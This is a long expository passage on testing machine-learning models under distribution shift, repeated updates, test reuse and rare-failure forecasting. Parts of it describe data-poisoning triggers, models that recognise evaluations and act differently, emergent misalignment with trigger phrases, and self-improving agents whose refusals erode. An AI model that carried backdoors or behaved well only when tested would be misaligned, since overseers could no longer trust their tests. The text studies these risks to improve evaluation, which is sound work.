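Miller and colleagues prove that models' accuracies on familiar and shifted data fall near a line on the probit scale in a simple case with two classes, normally distributed features and a linear classifier. If a shift multiplies the distance between the class averages by α and the noise by γ, it multiplies probit-scale accuracy by about α/γ. With α = 0.7 and γ = 1, a model with 95% accuracy on familiar data would fall to about 87.5% on shifted data, and one with 99% would fall to about 94.8%. The shift can also move the class averages in a random direction, which scatters models around the line, but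 this scatter shrinks as the number of features grows. The proof requires the direction of the shift to be independent of the model.

The results of D'Amour and colleagues show both this pattern and the one from the experiment with 50 random seeds, although the two seem to conflict. BiT was more accurate than ResNet-50 on ordinary photographs and on every type of damaged image, as the line would predict. Within each group of copies, held-out accuracy barely varied, so it could not predict the much larger differences on damaged images. A line across very different models can help a developer choose between them, but it is less useful for comparing this week's update with last week's, because their held-out scores will usually be almost equal.

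The linear relationship between accuracy on familiar data and accuracy on shifted data also depends on the type of shift. In the tumour dataset, models with 95% accuracy at familiar hospitals ranged from about 50% to 95% at a new one. Averaging each model over ten training runs did not remove this variation. On small photographs with added random noise, accuracy on the original images explained only 44% of the variation in accuracy on the noisy ones. When Miller and colleagues gave the noise the same pattern of correlations as the original images, that figure rose to 93%.

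The relationship between accuracy on familiar data and accuracy on shifted data can even reverse. In *Accuracy on the wrong line*, Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) trained more than 400 models on satellite images in which the region of the world was a misleading clue to the right answer, and corrupted the labels with a probability of 50%. Among models that fitted every training label, including the wrong ones, those with higher accuracy on familiar data had lower accuracy on shifted data. The usual positive relationship returned, though more weakly, when the models did not fit every wrong label, for example because training stopped early. With clean labels, the relationship was positive throughout, even though the misleading clue remained.

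A linear version of the prescription checker shows why. Suppose a positive score means "safe", and the relevant features of a prescription add 3 to its score. To memorise wrong labels, the model has put a weight of 0.1 on each of 100 irrelevant features, such as details of the form's layout. In the old hospitals, their contributions mostly cancel out. At a new hospital, each of these features might differ by 0.5 in the direction that lowers the score. Together they would subtract 5, changing the verdict to "unsafe". If there were only 20 such features, they would subtract 1, which is too little to change the verdict. Sanyal and colleagues prove that, under conditions like these, the probability of an error after the shift approaches 1 as the number of irrelevant features in use grows.

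More data may make this worse. In the simulations, larger training sets always improved accuracy on familiar inputs, but they reduced accuracy on shifted inputs when a fixed proportion of labels was wrong. The number of wrong labels grew with the training set. If pharmacists mislabel 0.1% of 200,000 prescriptions a week, the checker's training data gain 200 wrong labels a week, or more than 10,000 a year. The risk depends on whether the checker memorises them. The satellite experiment used 50% corruption, which is far more than most real datasets contain.

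### Averages and rare severe errors

Even if the two accuracies fell exactly on a line, lethal misses could go unnoticed because accuracy is an average. A checker with 95% accuracy in the newborn ward would be at the same point on the line whether its mistakes were all needless alarms or included missed lethal doses.

Rare failures also change the score too little to show on such a plot. The 50 copies of ResNet-50 had nearly identical held-out scores, but the standard deviation of those scores was still about a thousand times larger than the effect of one lethal miss in a million uses.

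Researchers could in principle test whether models' rates of lethal misses in the old wards and the new one also fall along a line. They would need to measure those rates for many models, using millions of labelled prescriptions from both settings. They would also have less reason to expect a line, because general improvements in a model reduce many common errors together, while a lethal miss may depend on whether the model has learned one particular fact, such as how an enzyme deficiency affects a certain drug. The hip-fracture detector, for example, missed a tenth of the subtle fractures despite its excellent overall performance.

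### Holding out a whole hospital

Cross-validation can test some kinds of shift if each fold is a complete group, such as a hospital, a camera or a period, a method called leave-one-group-out validation. With five hospitals, the developer trains on four, tests on the fifth, and repeats this until each hospital has been the test set. This estimates the error at a hospital the model has never seen. Ordinary cross-validation would put records from all five hospitals into every training set, so it would only estimate the error on new patients at those hospitals.

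Suppose the checker's error rates in the five tests are 0.9%, 1.0%, 1.1%, 1.2% and 5.8%. The average is 2.0%, but the 5.8% is more informative because it gives the developer a reason to find out how that hospital differs. Ordinary cross-validation might have reported about 1% for all five.

The drawback is a much smaller sample. Each hospital may contribute thousands of prescriptions, but there are only five hospitals. If the checker has no failures at five randomly chosen hospitals, it could still fail at up to 45% of all hospitals, by the calculation behind the rule of three, (1 − q)⁵ = 0.05. Testing twenty hospitals without a failure would lower that limit to 14%.

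Testing on new groups can still lead to better choices during development. Koh and colleagues chose settings using one set of unfamiliar groups, then tested on another set, and did as well as or better than with settings chosen on familiar data. They note that Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz found the opposite on another benchmark, which had fewer groups and sharper differences between them, such as cartoons and photographs. A group held out during development is therefore most useful when it differs from the training groups in roughly the way the next group will.

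Variety in the training groups may also reduce underspecification. In eight of the WILDS datasets, results from repeated training runs varied by an average of 2.6 points on the shifted tests and 2.0 on the familiar ones. These two figures are much closer to each other than the corresponding figures in the ResNet-50 experiment. Koh and colleagues suggest that their varied training data and their use of unfamiliar groups to choose settings might explain this, but they did not test it.

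Leave-one-group-out validation can only test differences that already exist between the groups. If all five hospitals treat only adults, this test, like any other split of their data, includes no newborns. If one of them has a newborn ward, holding that hospital out would reveal the problem. The developer could then train the released model on all five hospitals, including the newborns, but the model might next be used in another department missing from the data, such as a burns unit.

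Testing one difference at a time can miss failures that appear only when differences combine, even if the data contain each of them. On the WILDS satellite images, the gap in accuracy between regions of the world appeared only when the images also came from later years. A developer who held out a region from the same years would have missed it. The hospitals could miss a similar failure if they tested the checker separately on a new site and on a new year, then opened a new site the next year.

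### Behaviour that differs between tests and use

A model can also fail because something in its input changes its behaviour. Suppose an attacker adds prescriptions to the weekly training data, all with the same eight-digit reference code and all labelled "safe", whatever the dose. The next version of the checker may learn to approve any prescription with that code. The code is then a trigger, and the checker behaves normally without it.

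After such an attack, cross-validation can count the model's wrong approvals as correct, because any altered prescriptions in the held-out fold are also labelled "safe". If the attacker tampered with the model's weights instead, the trigger may not appear in the data at all. There are 100 million possible eight-digit codes, so even 3 million tests with different random codes would have only a 3% chance of including the right one. The attacker knows the code and can cause the failure at will, so how often it occurs in the test data doesn't indicate how often it will occur in use.

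The other possibility is that the model recognises when someone is testing it, which does not require a human-like motive. If every test prescription lacks a timestamp that the live system adds, the checker could learn to treat test and live prescriptions differently. A more capable model might infer from a request's content that it is part of an evaluation, and behave more cautiously.

Suppose the checker recognises a proportion r of the test prescriptions and always handles those safely. Only the other (1 − r)n tests then provide evidence about its behaviour in use, and the upper bound on its failure rate after n clean tests becomes

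3/[(1 − r)n].

If the checker recognises 99% of the tests, 3 million clean tests count as only 30,000, and the upper bound on the failure rate rises from one in a million to one in 10,000. If it recognises all of them, the tests provide no useful bound. The developer usually does not know what share of the tests the checker recognises, and would not find out by running more tests of the same kind.

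Weekly updates could make the problem worse. When the developer corrects failures found in tests, training may remove them only on inputs that look like tests. The next version would then pass the tests but behave the same as before in use.

The developer can make tests harder for the model to distinguish from ordinary use by replaying real prescriptions through the live system with all their usual details. Pharmacists can also check a random sample of the verdicts the model has already given in use. The model cannot distinguish these cases from ordinary use because they were not staged as tests, but the hospital may have acted on a verdict by the time pharmacists check it.

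## Experiments on models updated in sequence

Researchers who study continual learning train one model on a series of tasks and test it after each one. This is closer to the hospitals' weekly updates than testing a finished model is. But the usual way of scoring these experiments overstates how well the methods work, and it is easy to make the same mistakes when evaluating a deployed product.

### How researchers score a sequence of updates

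The most studied version of the problem is class-incremental learning, in which a model learns new classes in a series of tasks. For example, an image classifier might learn ten kinds of object in the first task and ten more in the next. After each task, it has to distinguish between all the classes it has been trained on so far. Researchers usually report two scores. Final accuracy is the accuracy on all the classes after the last task. Average accuracy is the mean of the accuracies measured after each task on the classes learned up to then. A model that scores 90%, 75% and 60% after three tasks has a final accuracy of 60% and an average accuracy of 75%.

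Every method has settings, such as the learning rate, which controls how far each training step moves the weights. Researchers usually run the whole sequence of tasks many times with different settings and report the best score on that same sequence. Cha and Cho (2024), in *Hyperparameters in Continual Learning*, object that developers couldn't do this in real use, because they have to choose the settings before the later tasks exist. They add that the practice overstates how well a method would do on a new sequence, and that many published studies even chose their settings on the test data.

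Suppose a researcher tries 30 equally good settings, and chance moves each score by about one percentage point. The best of the 30 scores will be about two points too high on average. The hospitals' forecast for next year would be too optimistic for the same reason if they replayed last year's 52 updates with 30 learning rates and used the best result as the forecast.

Cha and Cho use different datasets to choose settings and to evaluate them. They try 30 random combinations of settings on task sequences built from one dataset, with five random class orderings for each combination. They then test the best combination on the other dataset, divided into the same number of tasks, and report only those results. They ran about 8,000 experiments on 15 methods. The table shows six of those methods on sequences of ten tasks with ten classes each, using two sets of ImageNet photographs with no classes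 in common.

| Method | Average accuracy, dataset used for tuning | Average accuracy, new dataset | Final accuracy, new dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| BiC | 67.3% | 71.8% | 58.8% |
| WA | 69.5% | 72.9% | 59.9% |
| PODNet | 68.7% | 71.8% | 57.5% |
| DER | 72.9% | 77.1% | 70.2% |
| FOSTER | 72.0% | 68.4% | 61.5% |
| MEMO | 71.3% | 71.4% | 61.9% |

FOSTER and MEMO are the newest methods in the table. On the tuning dataset, FOSTER beat the older WA by 2.5 points in average accuracy, but on the new dataset it trailed WA by 4.5. MEMO went from 1.7 points ahead of WA to 1.6 behind, although chance could explain a difference of that size. Cha and Cho conclude that both are significantly inferior to the older methods. That fits their average accuracy but not their final accuracy, where both still beat BiC, WA and PODNet.

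DER scored highest on both datasets, but its number of parameters grows with each task. A ninth method, BEEF, broke down during training on some random seeds, so it has no score for the sequence of ten tasks. BEEF did as well as DER on a sequence of six tasks.

The results were similar for methods that start from a network already trained on a large image collection. With settings tuned on photographs of birds, the recent method EASE reached a final accuracy of 62.0% on ImageNet-R, which contains other kinds of images, while an older method, Adam-Adapter, reached 72.7%. With settings tuned on one half of ImageNet-R and tested on the other half over 20 tasks, EASE reached 75.2% and Adam-Adapter 70.7%. Settings seem to transfer better when the tuning data resemble the data the method is later used on.

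Ranpac was the best method in most of these comparisons, but it also had the most worrying result. With settings tuned on half of ImageNet-R, its final accuracy on bird photographs averaged 73.7% over five orderings, with a standard deviation of 31.5 points. This could be explained by four orderings that ended near 89% and one that ended near 11%. Its average accuracy over the sequence was 89.6%, with a standard deviation of 2 points, so any collapse must have come late. A hospital that judged its update procedure by average accuracy could miss a version of its model that had almost stopped working.

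These experiments measure common errors in image classifiers and assume the developer knows how many tasks are coming. But their main lesson applies to other products. For example, a developer that serves several hospital groups could choose the update settings on one group's year of data and report the results from another's. This would also be a step towards resampling whole streams.

### Drops between tests

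Testing only at the end of each task can miss failures during training, even if the scores are accurate. De Lange, van de Ven and Tuytelaars (2023) tested models after every training step in *Continual evaluation for lifelong learning*. Accuracy on earlier tasks dropped sharply as soon as training on a new task began, then largely recovered. This drop, which they named the stability gap, appeared even in methods that rehearse stored examples from earlier tasks and look stable in end-of-task tests.

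Their explanation is that, at the start of a new task, the model already fits the old examples well, so rehearsing them produces almost no correction to the weights. The new examples produce large errors and therefore large corrections, which dominate the first steps. The old examples begin to pull the weights back only once the model has got worse on them.

Under versioned updating, the gap normally doesn't affect patients, because only the finished version is put into use. It can matter if training stops early, for example because the update has a time limit. It matters much more under uninterrupted learning. Suppose the prescription checker learned while in use and its accuracy fell from 99% to 80% for the first 12 minutes of each weekly training session. At 200,000 prescriptions a week, it would check about 240 in that time and get about 48 wrong instead of two or three. A test after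 the session would still show 99% accuracy.

De Lange and colleagues therefore propose reporting the lowest accuracy a model reaches as well as its final accuracy. That minimum cannot be measured for rare failures, because the weights would change long before anyone finished the millions of tests needed.

### Better model or easier test

When the hospitals update both the checker and its test set, a change in the score could come from either. *Learning, Potential, and Retention* (Burgon, Sahiner and colleagues, 2026) proposes three measurements that separate the two causes. The researchers work at the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices in the United States and has rules on planned changes to them.

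Let S(M|D) be the score of model M on test set D, and let V be the number of the latest update. The first two measurements are

learning = S(M_V | D_V) − S(M_V₋₁ | D_V)

potential = S(M_V₋₁ | D_V₋₁) − S(M_V₋₁ | D_V).

Learning is the new model's score on the new test set minus the old model's score on the same set, so only the model differs. Potential is the old model's score on the old test set minus its score on the new one, so only the data differ. Potential is positive when the new data are harder for the old model, which means the model has something to learn from them. Subtracting potential from learning gives the ordinary change in score, S(M_V | D_V) − S(M_V₋₁ | D_V₋₁).

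Burgon and colleagues illustrate this with two imaginary products whose scores both rise from 0.6 to 0.8 after an update.

| | Old model, old test | Old model, new test | New model, new test | Learning | Potential |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Product A | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0 | −0.2 |
| Product B | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0 |

The update did not improve product A, whose new test set was easier. Someone who saw only the usual scores could not tell the two products apart.

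The reported score can also fall when an update has helped. Suppose last week's prescription checker scored 99.0% on last week's prescriptions, but the hospitals have since taken on dialysis patients and it scores only 98.2% on this week's. The updated version scores 98.8%. The reported score has fallen by 0.2 points, but learning is 0.6 and potential is 0.8. The update made up for only part of the added difficulty.

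Retention, the third measurement, is a weighted average of the new model's scores on earlier test sets. The weights shrink exponentially with age. A test set that is t updates older than the most recent earlier one gets a weight proportional to e^(−λt), and Burgon and colleagues use λ = 0.5. At the third update, the three earlier test sets would get weights of about 51%, 31% and 19%, from newest to oldest.

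That value would be a poor choice for a weekly product. After a year, all the test sets more than ten updates old would together carry less than 1% of the weight. If the checker's accuracy on all of them fell from 99% to 50%, retention would drop by only about 0.3 points. Burgon and colleagues say that the rate of decay should depend on the use. Some discount makes sense if the hospitals no longer see patients like those in the old data, but not for a set of known lethal doses, because those doses stay lethal.

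Burgon and colleagues tried the measurements on a network that classifies chest X-rays as showing a disease or not. At release and at each of four updates, they used data from 1,050 patients for training, 150 for choosing settings and 300 for testing, half of them with the disease. The mix of patient populations, defined by image source and type of X-ray equipment, changed from step to step. They repeated each experiment 25 times and scored the models by AUC.

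In the first experiment, one patient population gradually replaced another. Potential was highest when the new population first appeared, learning followed it closely, and both performance and retention stayed fairly stable. In the second, the data changed in the same way, but updates changed only the last layer of the network. Performance declined step by step because learning never reached potential. Retention held steady, which suggests that the model still worked for the old patients but could not adapt to the new ones.

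The third experiment introduced two new populations in quick succession, and potential and learning jumped each time. The model scored highest at the second update, when potential was lowest, so that score came more from an easier test set than from any improvement in the model. At the third update, performance fell slightly while retention rose.

Tests on 300 patients are too small to show rare failures. If a version missed none of the 150 patients with the disease, its true miss rate could still be as high as 2% by the rule of three. Even the AUC is imprecise at this size. For a true value of 0.8, the 95% margin is about 0.05 either way by a standard formula. The 25 repetitions make the average result more precise, but a manufacturer has only one model with one history, so it has no repetitions to average. Learning is measured as the difference between two versions' scores, so it can be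 zero when both versions share a lethal fault.

### Testing every update on the same data

New labelled data are expensive, so a developer may prefer to use one test set for every version. The test set becomes unreliable sooner if its results influence later versions.

Suppose first that they don't, because the developer fixed all k versions in advance. Hardt and Recht (2021), in their textbook *Patterns, Predictions, and Actions*, use the bound

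2k·exp(−2ε²n)

for the probability that at least one of k fixed models has a test error more than ε away from its true error, where n is the number of test examples. The largest error to expect among the models therefore grows only like √(log k/n). Going from 10 versions to 1,000 makes log k three times as large and the error about 1.7 times as large.

In practice, the developer looks at the results and adjusts the next version. Hardt and Recht use random guessing to show how this can inflate a test score. An analyst creates k models that answer yes or no at random, scores them all on the test set, keeps those that got more than half right, and combines their answers by majority vote. Each of the kept models beat 50% by luck on these particular test examples, and the vote adds their small advantages together. The combined model's score exceeds 50% by an amount that grows like √(k/n), where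 n is the number of test examples, although its true accuracy is exactly 50%. With 1,000 random models and 10,000 test examples, the score would be about 57%.

Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, produced a larger error with a procedure that many analysts would consider careful. They generated 20,000 records, each with 10,000 random features and a random label, and held out half of them. They kept the features whose correlation with the label was large enough and had the same sign in both halves, then chose the 500 with the strongest correlation in the training half. A classifier built from these features scored over 63% on the held-out data, though no classifier's true accuracy could exceed 50%. They note that cross-validation would not have prevented this, because the analyst would still have used the same data to choose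 the features and to validate the result.

Their remedy is a program that controls the analyst's access to the held-out data. The analyst submits a model, and the program compares its average scores on the training and held-out data. If the two are close, the program returns the training score, which tells the analyst almost nothing new about the held-out data. If they differ by more than a threshold, it returns the held-out score with random noise added. After it has returned a fixed number of these noisy scores, the program stops answering. The number of models it can score grows exponentially with the size of the held-out set, provided few of them reveal overfitting.

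In the experiment with random labels, the program prevented the false 63% accuracy, and when 20 of the features did predict the label, the analyst still found a good classifier. However, the threshold was 4 percentage points, so the reported accuracy could be wrong by about that much. That much error is acceptable when the goal is to protect an accuracy score, but it would hide any change in the rate of lethal misses.

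### The cost of testing 52 versions

Hardt and Recht's bound also gives the number of examples needed to test a year of updates. Suppose the hospitals want 95% confidence that the measured error rates of all 52 versions are within one percentage point of the truth. Setting 2k·exp(−2ε²n) = 0.05, with k = 52 and ε = 0.01, gives

n = ln(2 × 52/0.05)/(2 × 0.01²) ≈ 38,000.

If the developer had fixed all 52 versions in advance, one set of 38,000 prescriptions would be enough for the whole year. When the results influence later versions, the developer has to count every version it might have built. If each test has only two possible outcomes, pass or fail, there are two possible second versions, four possible third versions, and about 2⁵² in all. If the developer sees the exact score, each test has n + 1 possible outcomes, so there are far more possible versions. Replacing k with these counts in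 the same formula gives the following totals.

| Way of testing 52 versions | Labelled prescriptions in total |
|---|---|
| One test set, with all versions fixed in advance | 38,000 |
| One test set, with only "pass" or "fail" reported | 200,000 |
| One test set, with exact scores reported | 4 million |
| A fresh test set for each version | 2 million |

Each fresh set needs 38,000 prescriptions, about a fifth of what the hospitals write in a week. At one minute per prescription, checking one set would take 16 full-time pharmacists about a week. The hospitals would then know each error rate only to within one percentage point, a margin 10,000 times the rate of lethal misses in the example.

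The figure of 38,000 is cautious because the bound holds for any error rate. If the checker's true error rate stays near 1%, between 1,000 and 2,000 fresh prescriptions per version would give the same precision. A sample of that size would also reveal a much worse version, so fresh testing is practical for ordinary mistakes.

### Approving one change after another

In *Sequential algorithmic modification with test data reuse*, Feng, Pennello and colleagues (2022) use the tree of possible versions to decide which updates to approve. They treat each proposed update as unacceptable until the test shows otherwise, and tell the developer only whether it passed. They aim to keep the chance of ever approving an unacceptable update below a chosen limit, such as 10%.

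A simple method, the Bonferroni correction, divides this 10% equally among all the tests in the tree. With 15 updates there are 2¹⁵ − 1 = 32,767 possible tests, so each gets about 0.0003%, and a good update has little chance of passing. Feng and colleagues propose less wasteful methods, in which the share of an update that passes goes to the tests that follow. The methods also account for how similar successive versions are, because two nearly identical models rarely benefit from different flukes.

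In the paper's most powerful method, the developer states in advance how it would update the model if it never saw a test result. The developer also builds the versions this plan would produce, but nobody deploys them or learns how they scored. The closer the real versions stay to the plan, the smaller the correction.

In one simulation, the original model was already the best possible, so all 50 proposed changes were unacceptable. The simulated developer searched for changes that happened to fit the 100 examples in the test set. Testing each change separately at the 10% level, without any correction, led to at least one bad approval 75% of the time. Judging by the tests, the AUC had risen by at least 0.02 by the end, but on average it had actually fallen by 0.025. The corrected methods kept the rate of bad approvals at 10%.

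A second simulation tested whether good updates could still pass. The developer retrained its model on a growing pool of data and could submit up to 15 updates for testing on a set of 800 examples. With the Bonferroni correction, an average of two updates passed, and the final approved model had an average AUC of 0.75. With the method that uses a stated plan, an average of 5.5 passed, and the final AUC averaged 0.80. The methods ranked in the same order, with smaller differences, for a model that predicts dangerously low blood pressure in intensive care, tested on 500 admissions.

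All these guarantees stop holding as the patients change. Burgon and colleagues therefore renew the test data at each update, while Feng and colleagues reuse theirs because good medical test data are scarce. The hospitals could combine the two approaches, with a fixed test of known dangerous prescriptions that every version must pass and a smaller fresh sample each week.

### Why public benchmarks have lasted

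Public benchmarks can test these warnings because thousands of researchers have tuned their models on the same few test sets for years. Hardt and Recht describe several attempts to measure the damage. Researchers built new test sets for ImageNet and CIFAR-10, a collection of small images, by following the original procedures as closely as they could. For MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, they recovered 50,000 test images that the creators had left out of the standard release.

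Every model was less accurate on the new ImageNet and CIFAR-10 images, but their ranking stayed much the same, as in *Accuracy on the Line*. Heavy overfitting to the old test set should have hurt the newest models most, because their designers had had the longest to learn from it. But on CIFAR-10, the most accurate models lost the least accuracy. Hardt and Recht attribute the general drop to small differences between the old and new images.

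Mania, Miller and colleagues (2019), in *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse*, offer an explanation. They compared 66 ImageNet models in pairs and counted how often both were right or both were wrong about the same image. This happened for 85% of images, compared with the 62% expected if the models had made their mistakes independently.

Reusing a test set is safer when the models are similar. If two models fail on the same images and the test set happens to contain too few hard ones, both scores will be too high by about the same amount. The second model therefore adds little to the chance that some score is badly wrong. The standard calculation guarantees that about 257,000 models of typical accuracy, all fixed in advance, could share ImageNet's 50,000 test images and all score within one percentage point of their true accuracy. Taking similarity into account raises that number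 about fourfold.

Publishing habits may also help. Researchers mostly report a model only if it beats the previous best, so many small differences in score never influence anyone else. Hardt and Recht describe a program called Ladder that applies the same rule, announcing a new score only when it is clearly better than the best so far. Ladder suits a competition but would be dangerous in a hospital, because if an update made the checker worse, the program would keep displaying the old score.

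This evidence is reassuring about the accuracy of weekly versions, which are probably at least as similar to one another as the 66 ImageNet models, but much less reassuring about rare failures. Similar versions are likely to miss the same lethal dose, so 52 passes may be little better evidence of safety than one. Tests for rare failures also depend on very few examples. If three of the 10,000 prescriptions in a test set reveal a lethal fault, a developer could train the model to handle those three and barely change its accuracy. The safety result would go from three failures to none, and none of the replications would detect overfitting on that scale.

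### Safety behaviour after further training

In the experiments described so far, the harm from an update was a loss of accuracy on the task. An update can also weaken behaviour that a developer trained into a language model for safety, such as refusing to help with a crime, even when the update has nothing to do with safety.

In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) trained OpenAI's language model GPT-4o on 6,000 coding examples whose answers contained security flaws without mentioning them. On a selected set of questions unrelated to code, the trained model gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time, such as praising the idea of AI enslaving humans, while the original model gave none. Cross-validation on the 6,000 examples would have indicated that training had gone well, because the model had learned to write such code and no fold contained the kind of question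 that revealed the misalignment.

A variation of the experiment produced misalignment that testing is less likely to detect. When the flawed code appeared only in examples with a particular trigger phrase, the trained model gave misaligned answers almost exclusively when the phrase was present. An ordinary safety test after the update would have found very little wrong.

*Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) studied agents (language models that use software tools to carry out tasks) that improve themselves from experience. It examined four things such an agent can change: the model's weights, its memory of earlier tasks, its tools and its workflow (the order in which it does things). All four kinds of change led to safety problems, including in agents built on leading models. Agents that had accumulated memories became less likely to refuse harmful requests, and some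 agents created or reused tools with security flaws.

This can happen without an attacker. If a customer service agent stores past conversations with their ratings, and customers who got refunds gave high ratings, the agent may start offering refunds to people who never asked for one. Its weights haven't changed, so a safety review of the model file would still appear to apply. Cursor's Composer trains on users' reactions, so similar pressure acts on its weights.

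The laboratory results show that safety behaviour can erode, but not how often it does in products whose developers test for it. The reported changes are also large enough to detect with modest tests. If an update cut an agent's refusals of harmful requests from 99% to 90%, a test of 300 such requests would find about 30 failures instead of three. But 10,000 tests would usually fail to detect an increase in the rate of a catastrophic action from one to ten in a million uses. Ruling out the higher rate would take about 300,000 tests without a failure after every update.

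### Proofs that survive an update

For some properties, a proof can replace the tests. In formal verification, a program proves that a network's output satisfies a stated condition for every input in a stated range, including rare inputs and inputs that don't appear in the data. But the proof applies to one set of weights, and retraining can invalidate it. *Certified Continual Learning for Neural Network Regression* (Pham and Sun, 2024) presents a way to train a verified network on new data while preserving the proven properties for as long as possible. In its experiments, the updated networks kept these properties and often remained accurate.

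One way to see how a proof can outlast an update is to prove the property for a whole range of weights. Suppose a very simple prescription checker computes

score = w × dose − v × familiarity

and flags the prescription if the score is above 1. Dose is a multiple of the recommended maximum, and familiarity, from 0 to 1, measures how often pharmacists have approved similar prescriptions. The released model has w = 2 and v = 3. The hospitals want a guarantee that it will flag any dose of at least three times the maximum, however familiar the prescription looks. The lowest score for such a dose is 3 × 2 − 3 = 3, so the guarantee holds.

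The developer now allows updates to move w between 1.6 and 2.4, and v between 2.5 and 3.5. The worst combination gives a score of 3 × 1.6 − 3.5 = 1.3, which is above 1. Every version within these limits therefore has the property, so nobody needs to test for it again. An update to w = 1.5 and v = 3.6 would give a score of 0.9 and let a triple dose through, so the training program must reject it or move the weights back.

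When a model has millions of weights in many layers, the calculation has to allow for combinations of errors that may never occur together. This can make the provable limits very narrow and leave the model little room to learn, as in the X-ray experiment where updates could change only the last layer.

The larger restriction is that someone has to write the property down in terms of the model's inputs and outputs. A maximum dose per kilogram of body weight is easy to express, and proving it would protect newborns even if the developer had no newborn prescriptions. A rule for patients with the enzyme deficiency is also possible, but it wouldn't protect a patient whose record doesn't mention the deficiency. Nobody has a formula that separates a chatbot's harmful answers from its harmless ones, so there is no such property to prove for a chatbot.

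## Experiments that forecast or search for rare failures

A chatbot's developer has no formula to prove, so must rely on tests, and a test of practical size will usually contain no catastrophic failure. Researchers have tried to learn more from tests by measuring how close the model comes to failing and extrapolating to a larger number of uses, or by searching for inputs on which it does fail.

### Near misses

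Suppose the prescription checker is a language model that answers "flag" or "approve". Language models give every possible next word a probability and usually pick one at random according to those probabilities. A single test on a lethal prescription shows only whether the model passed or failed that time, but the developer can also look up the probability it gave to "approve".

The probability a checker assigns to "approve" can distinguish two checkers that both flag all of 1,000 lethal prescriptions. By the rule of three, each might still approve up to 3 in 1,000. But if the first never gave "approve" more than one chance in a billion, while the second gave it one chance in 10,000 on its worst prescription, the second is much closer to approving a lethal prescription.

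*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) defines a query's elicitation probability as the probability that the query produces the behaviour in question. If only one specific output counts as a failure, a single run of the model is enough to compute this probability. If many differently worded answers would be harmful, the developer has to estimate it by sampling answers repeatedly. A query that gets a harmful answer in 3 of 500 samples has an estimated elicitation probability of 0.6%, although a single sample would almost certainly have looked safe.

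### Extending a line to deployment scale

Jones and colleagues use the highest elicitation probabilities in a small test to forecast the highest ones in a much larger deployment. They first convert each probability p into a score,

ψ = −ln(−ln p),

which rises with p and spreads out the tiny probabilities. They then take the ten highest scores and pair each with the share of queries that reach it. In a test of 1,000 queries, the highest score has a share of about 1 in 1,000 and the tenth highest a share of about 1 in 100. Through these ten points they fit a straight line,

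ln(share) = aψ + b,

and extend it. The score that one query in n exceeds is then −(ln n + b)/a, which they convert back into a probability.

The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the statistics of maxima. Under fairly general conditions, the upper end of a distribution approaches one of three standard shapes. Jones and colleagues assume the Gumbel shape, for which the logarithm of the share falls in a straight line as the score rises.

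Suppose the developer computes the approval probability for 1,000 lethal prescriptions. The fitted line passes through a probability of 10⁻⁶ at the share of 1 in 100, and 10⁻⁴ at the share of 1 in 1,000, so the exponent shrinks by a third. If the line stays straight, the exponent shrinks by another third each time the share falls by another factor of ten.

| Share of lethal prescriptions | Score ψ | Approval probability they reach | Basis |
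|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | −2.63 | 1 in 1,000,000 | Test |
| 1 in 1,000 | −2.22 | 1 in 10,000 | Test |
| 1 in 10,000 | −1.81 | 1 in 460 | Forecast |
| 1 in 100,000 | −1.41 | 1 in 60 | Forecast |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | −1.00 | 1 in 15 | Forecast |

Adding up the risk along the whole line gives an expected 0.13 approvals in 100,000 lethal prescriptions, or a 12% chance of at least one. In a million lethal prescriptions, the chance of at least one approval is about 74%, even though the checker would probably still flag the worst of them 14 times out of 15. Jones and colleagues also found in their experiments that the total risk can be high even when no single query has a high elicitation probability.

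The rule of three would allow up to 300 approvals in 100,000 after the same 1,000 tests. The forecast is more than 2,000 times lower, and the whole difference depends on the line staying straight. The forecast is also sensitive to a few test results. If the line gave a probability of 1 in 1,000, instead of 1 in 10,000, at the share of 1 in 1,000, the forecast for the worst prescription in 100,000 would rise from 1 in 60 to about 1 in 6.

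### How accurate the forecasts were

For each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, Jones and colleagues used a language model to write 100,000 queries intended to elicit instructions for making it. In most experiments, they measured the probability that a model would answer with one particular harmful sentence. They tested two of Anthropic's assistants from 2024 and their base models.

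Forecasts from 900 queries of the highest elicitation probability among 90,000 were within a factor of ten of the truth in 86% of cases. Across all combinations of test and deployment size, some with only 100 test queries, forecasts were much worse on average, with a typical error of a factor of about 50 on a logarithmic scale.

The comparison method was a log-normal forecast, which fits a bell curve to all the scores instead of fitting a line to the top ten. Its typical error was a factor of about 250, and it underestimated the highest probability in 72% of forecasts, compared with 34% for the line. The bell curve probably did worse because its shape depends mostly on ordinary queries, which provide little information about the extreme ones.

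The gap was wider for forecasts of the share of queries that would cross a threshold almost no test query had crossed, such as a 50% chance of producing a harmful keyword. The line was typically off by a factor of six or seven, and the bell curve by a factor of 2,000 or more. In a smaller and more realistic experiment, the researchers sampled whole answers and checked them for a telltale keyword. In 75% of cases, the forecasts correctly predicted whether any query would have more than a 50% chance of producing an answer with that keyword.

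These experiments extrapolated by a factor of at most 1,000, because the researchers had to generate the larger set to check the forecast. A deployment of billions of queries would require a longer extrapolation, which nobody has checked. Jones and colleagues also assume that test and deployment queries come from the same source. They point out that attackers may adapt their queries to the model and that users may use it in new settings.

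### Inputs that leave no trace in the test

Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, analyse where the errors of these forecasts come from. If the source stays the same, the forecast of the highest score minus its actual value is approximately

noise + curvature − missing kinds.

The noise arises because another sample of queries would give a different top ten, and therefore a different line. With the usual way of assigning shares to the top scores, this noise makes the forecast too high on average, which may be why Jones and colleagues overestimated more often than they underestimated. The curvature term covers tails that are not straight. The forecast is too low if the scores of rarer queries rise faster than the line, and too high if they level off.

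The third term can be much larger. Suppose one in 10,000 lethal prescriptions is for a patient with the enzyme deficiency, and the checker approves half of those. A test of 1,000 lethal prescriptions has a 90% chance of including none of these patients, in which case the developer would fit the line only to other patients. Among 100,000 lethal prescriptions, about ten would be for patients with the deficiency, and the checker would approve about five of those, compared with the 0.13 approvals forecast from the line.

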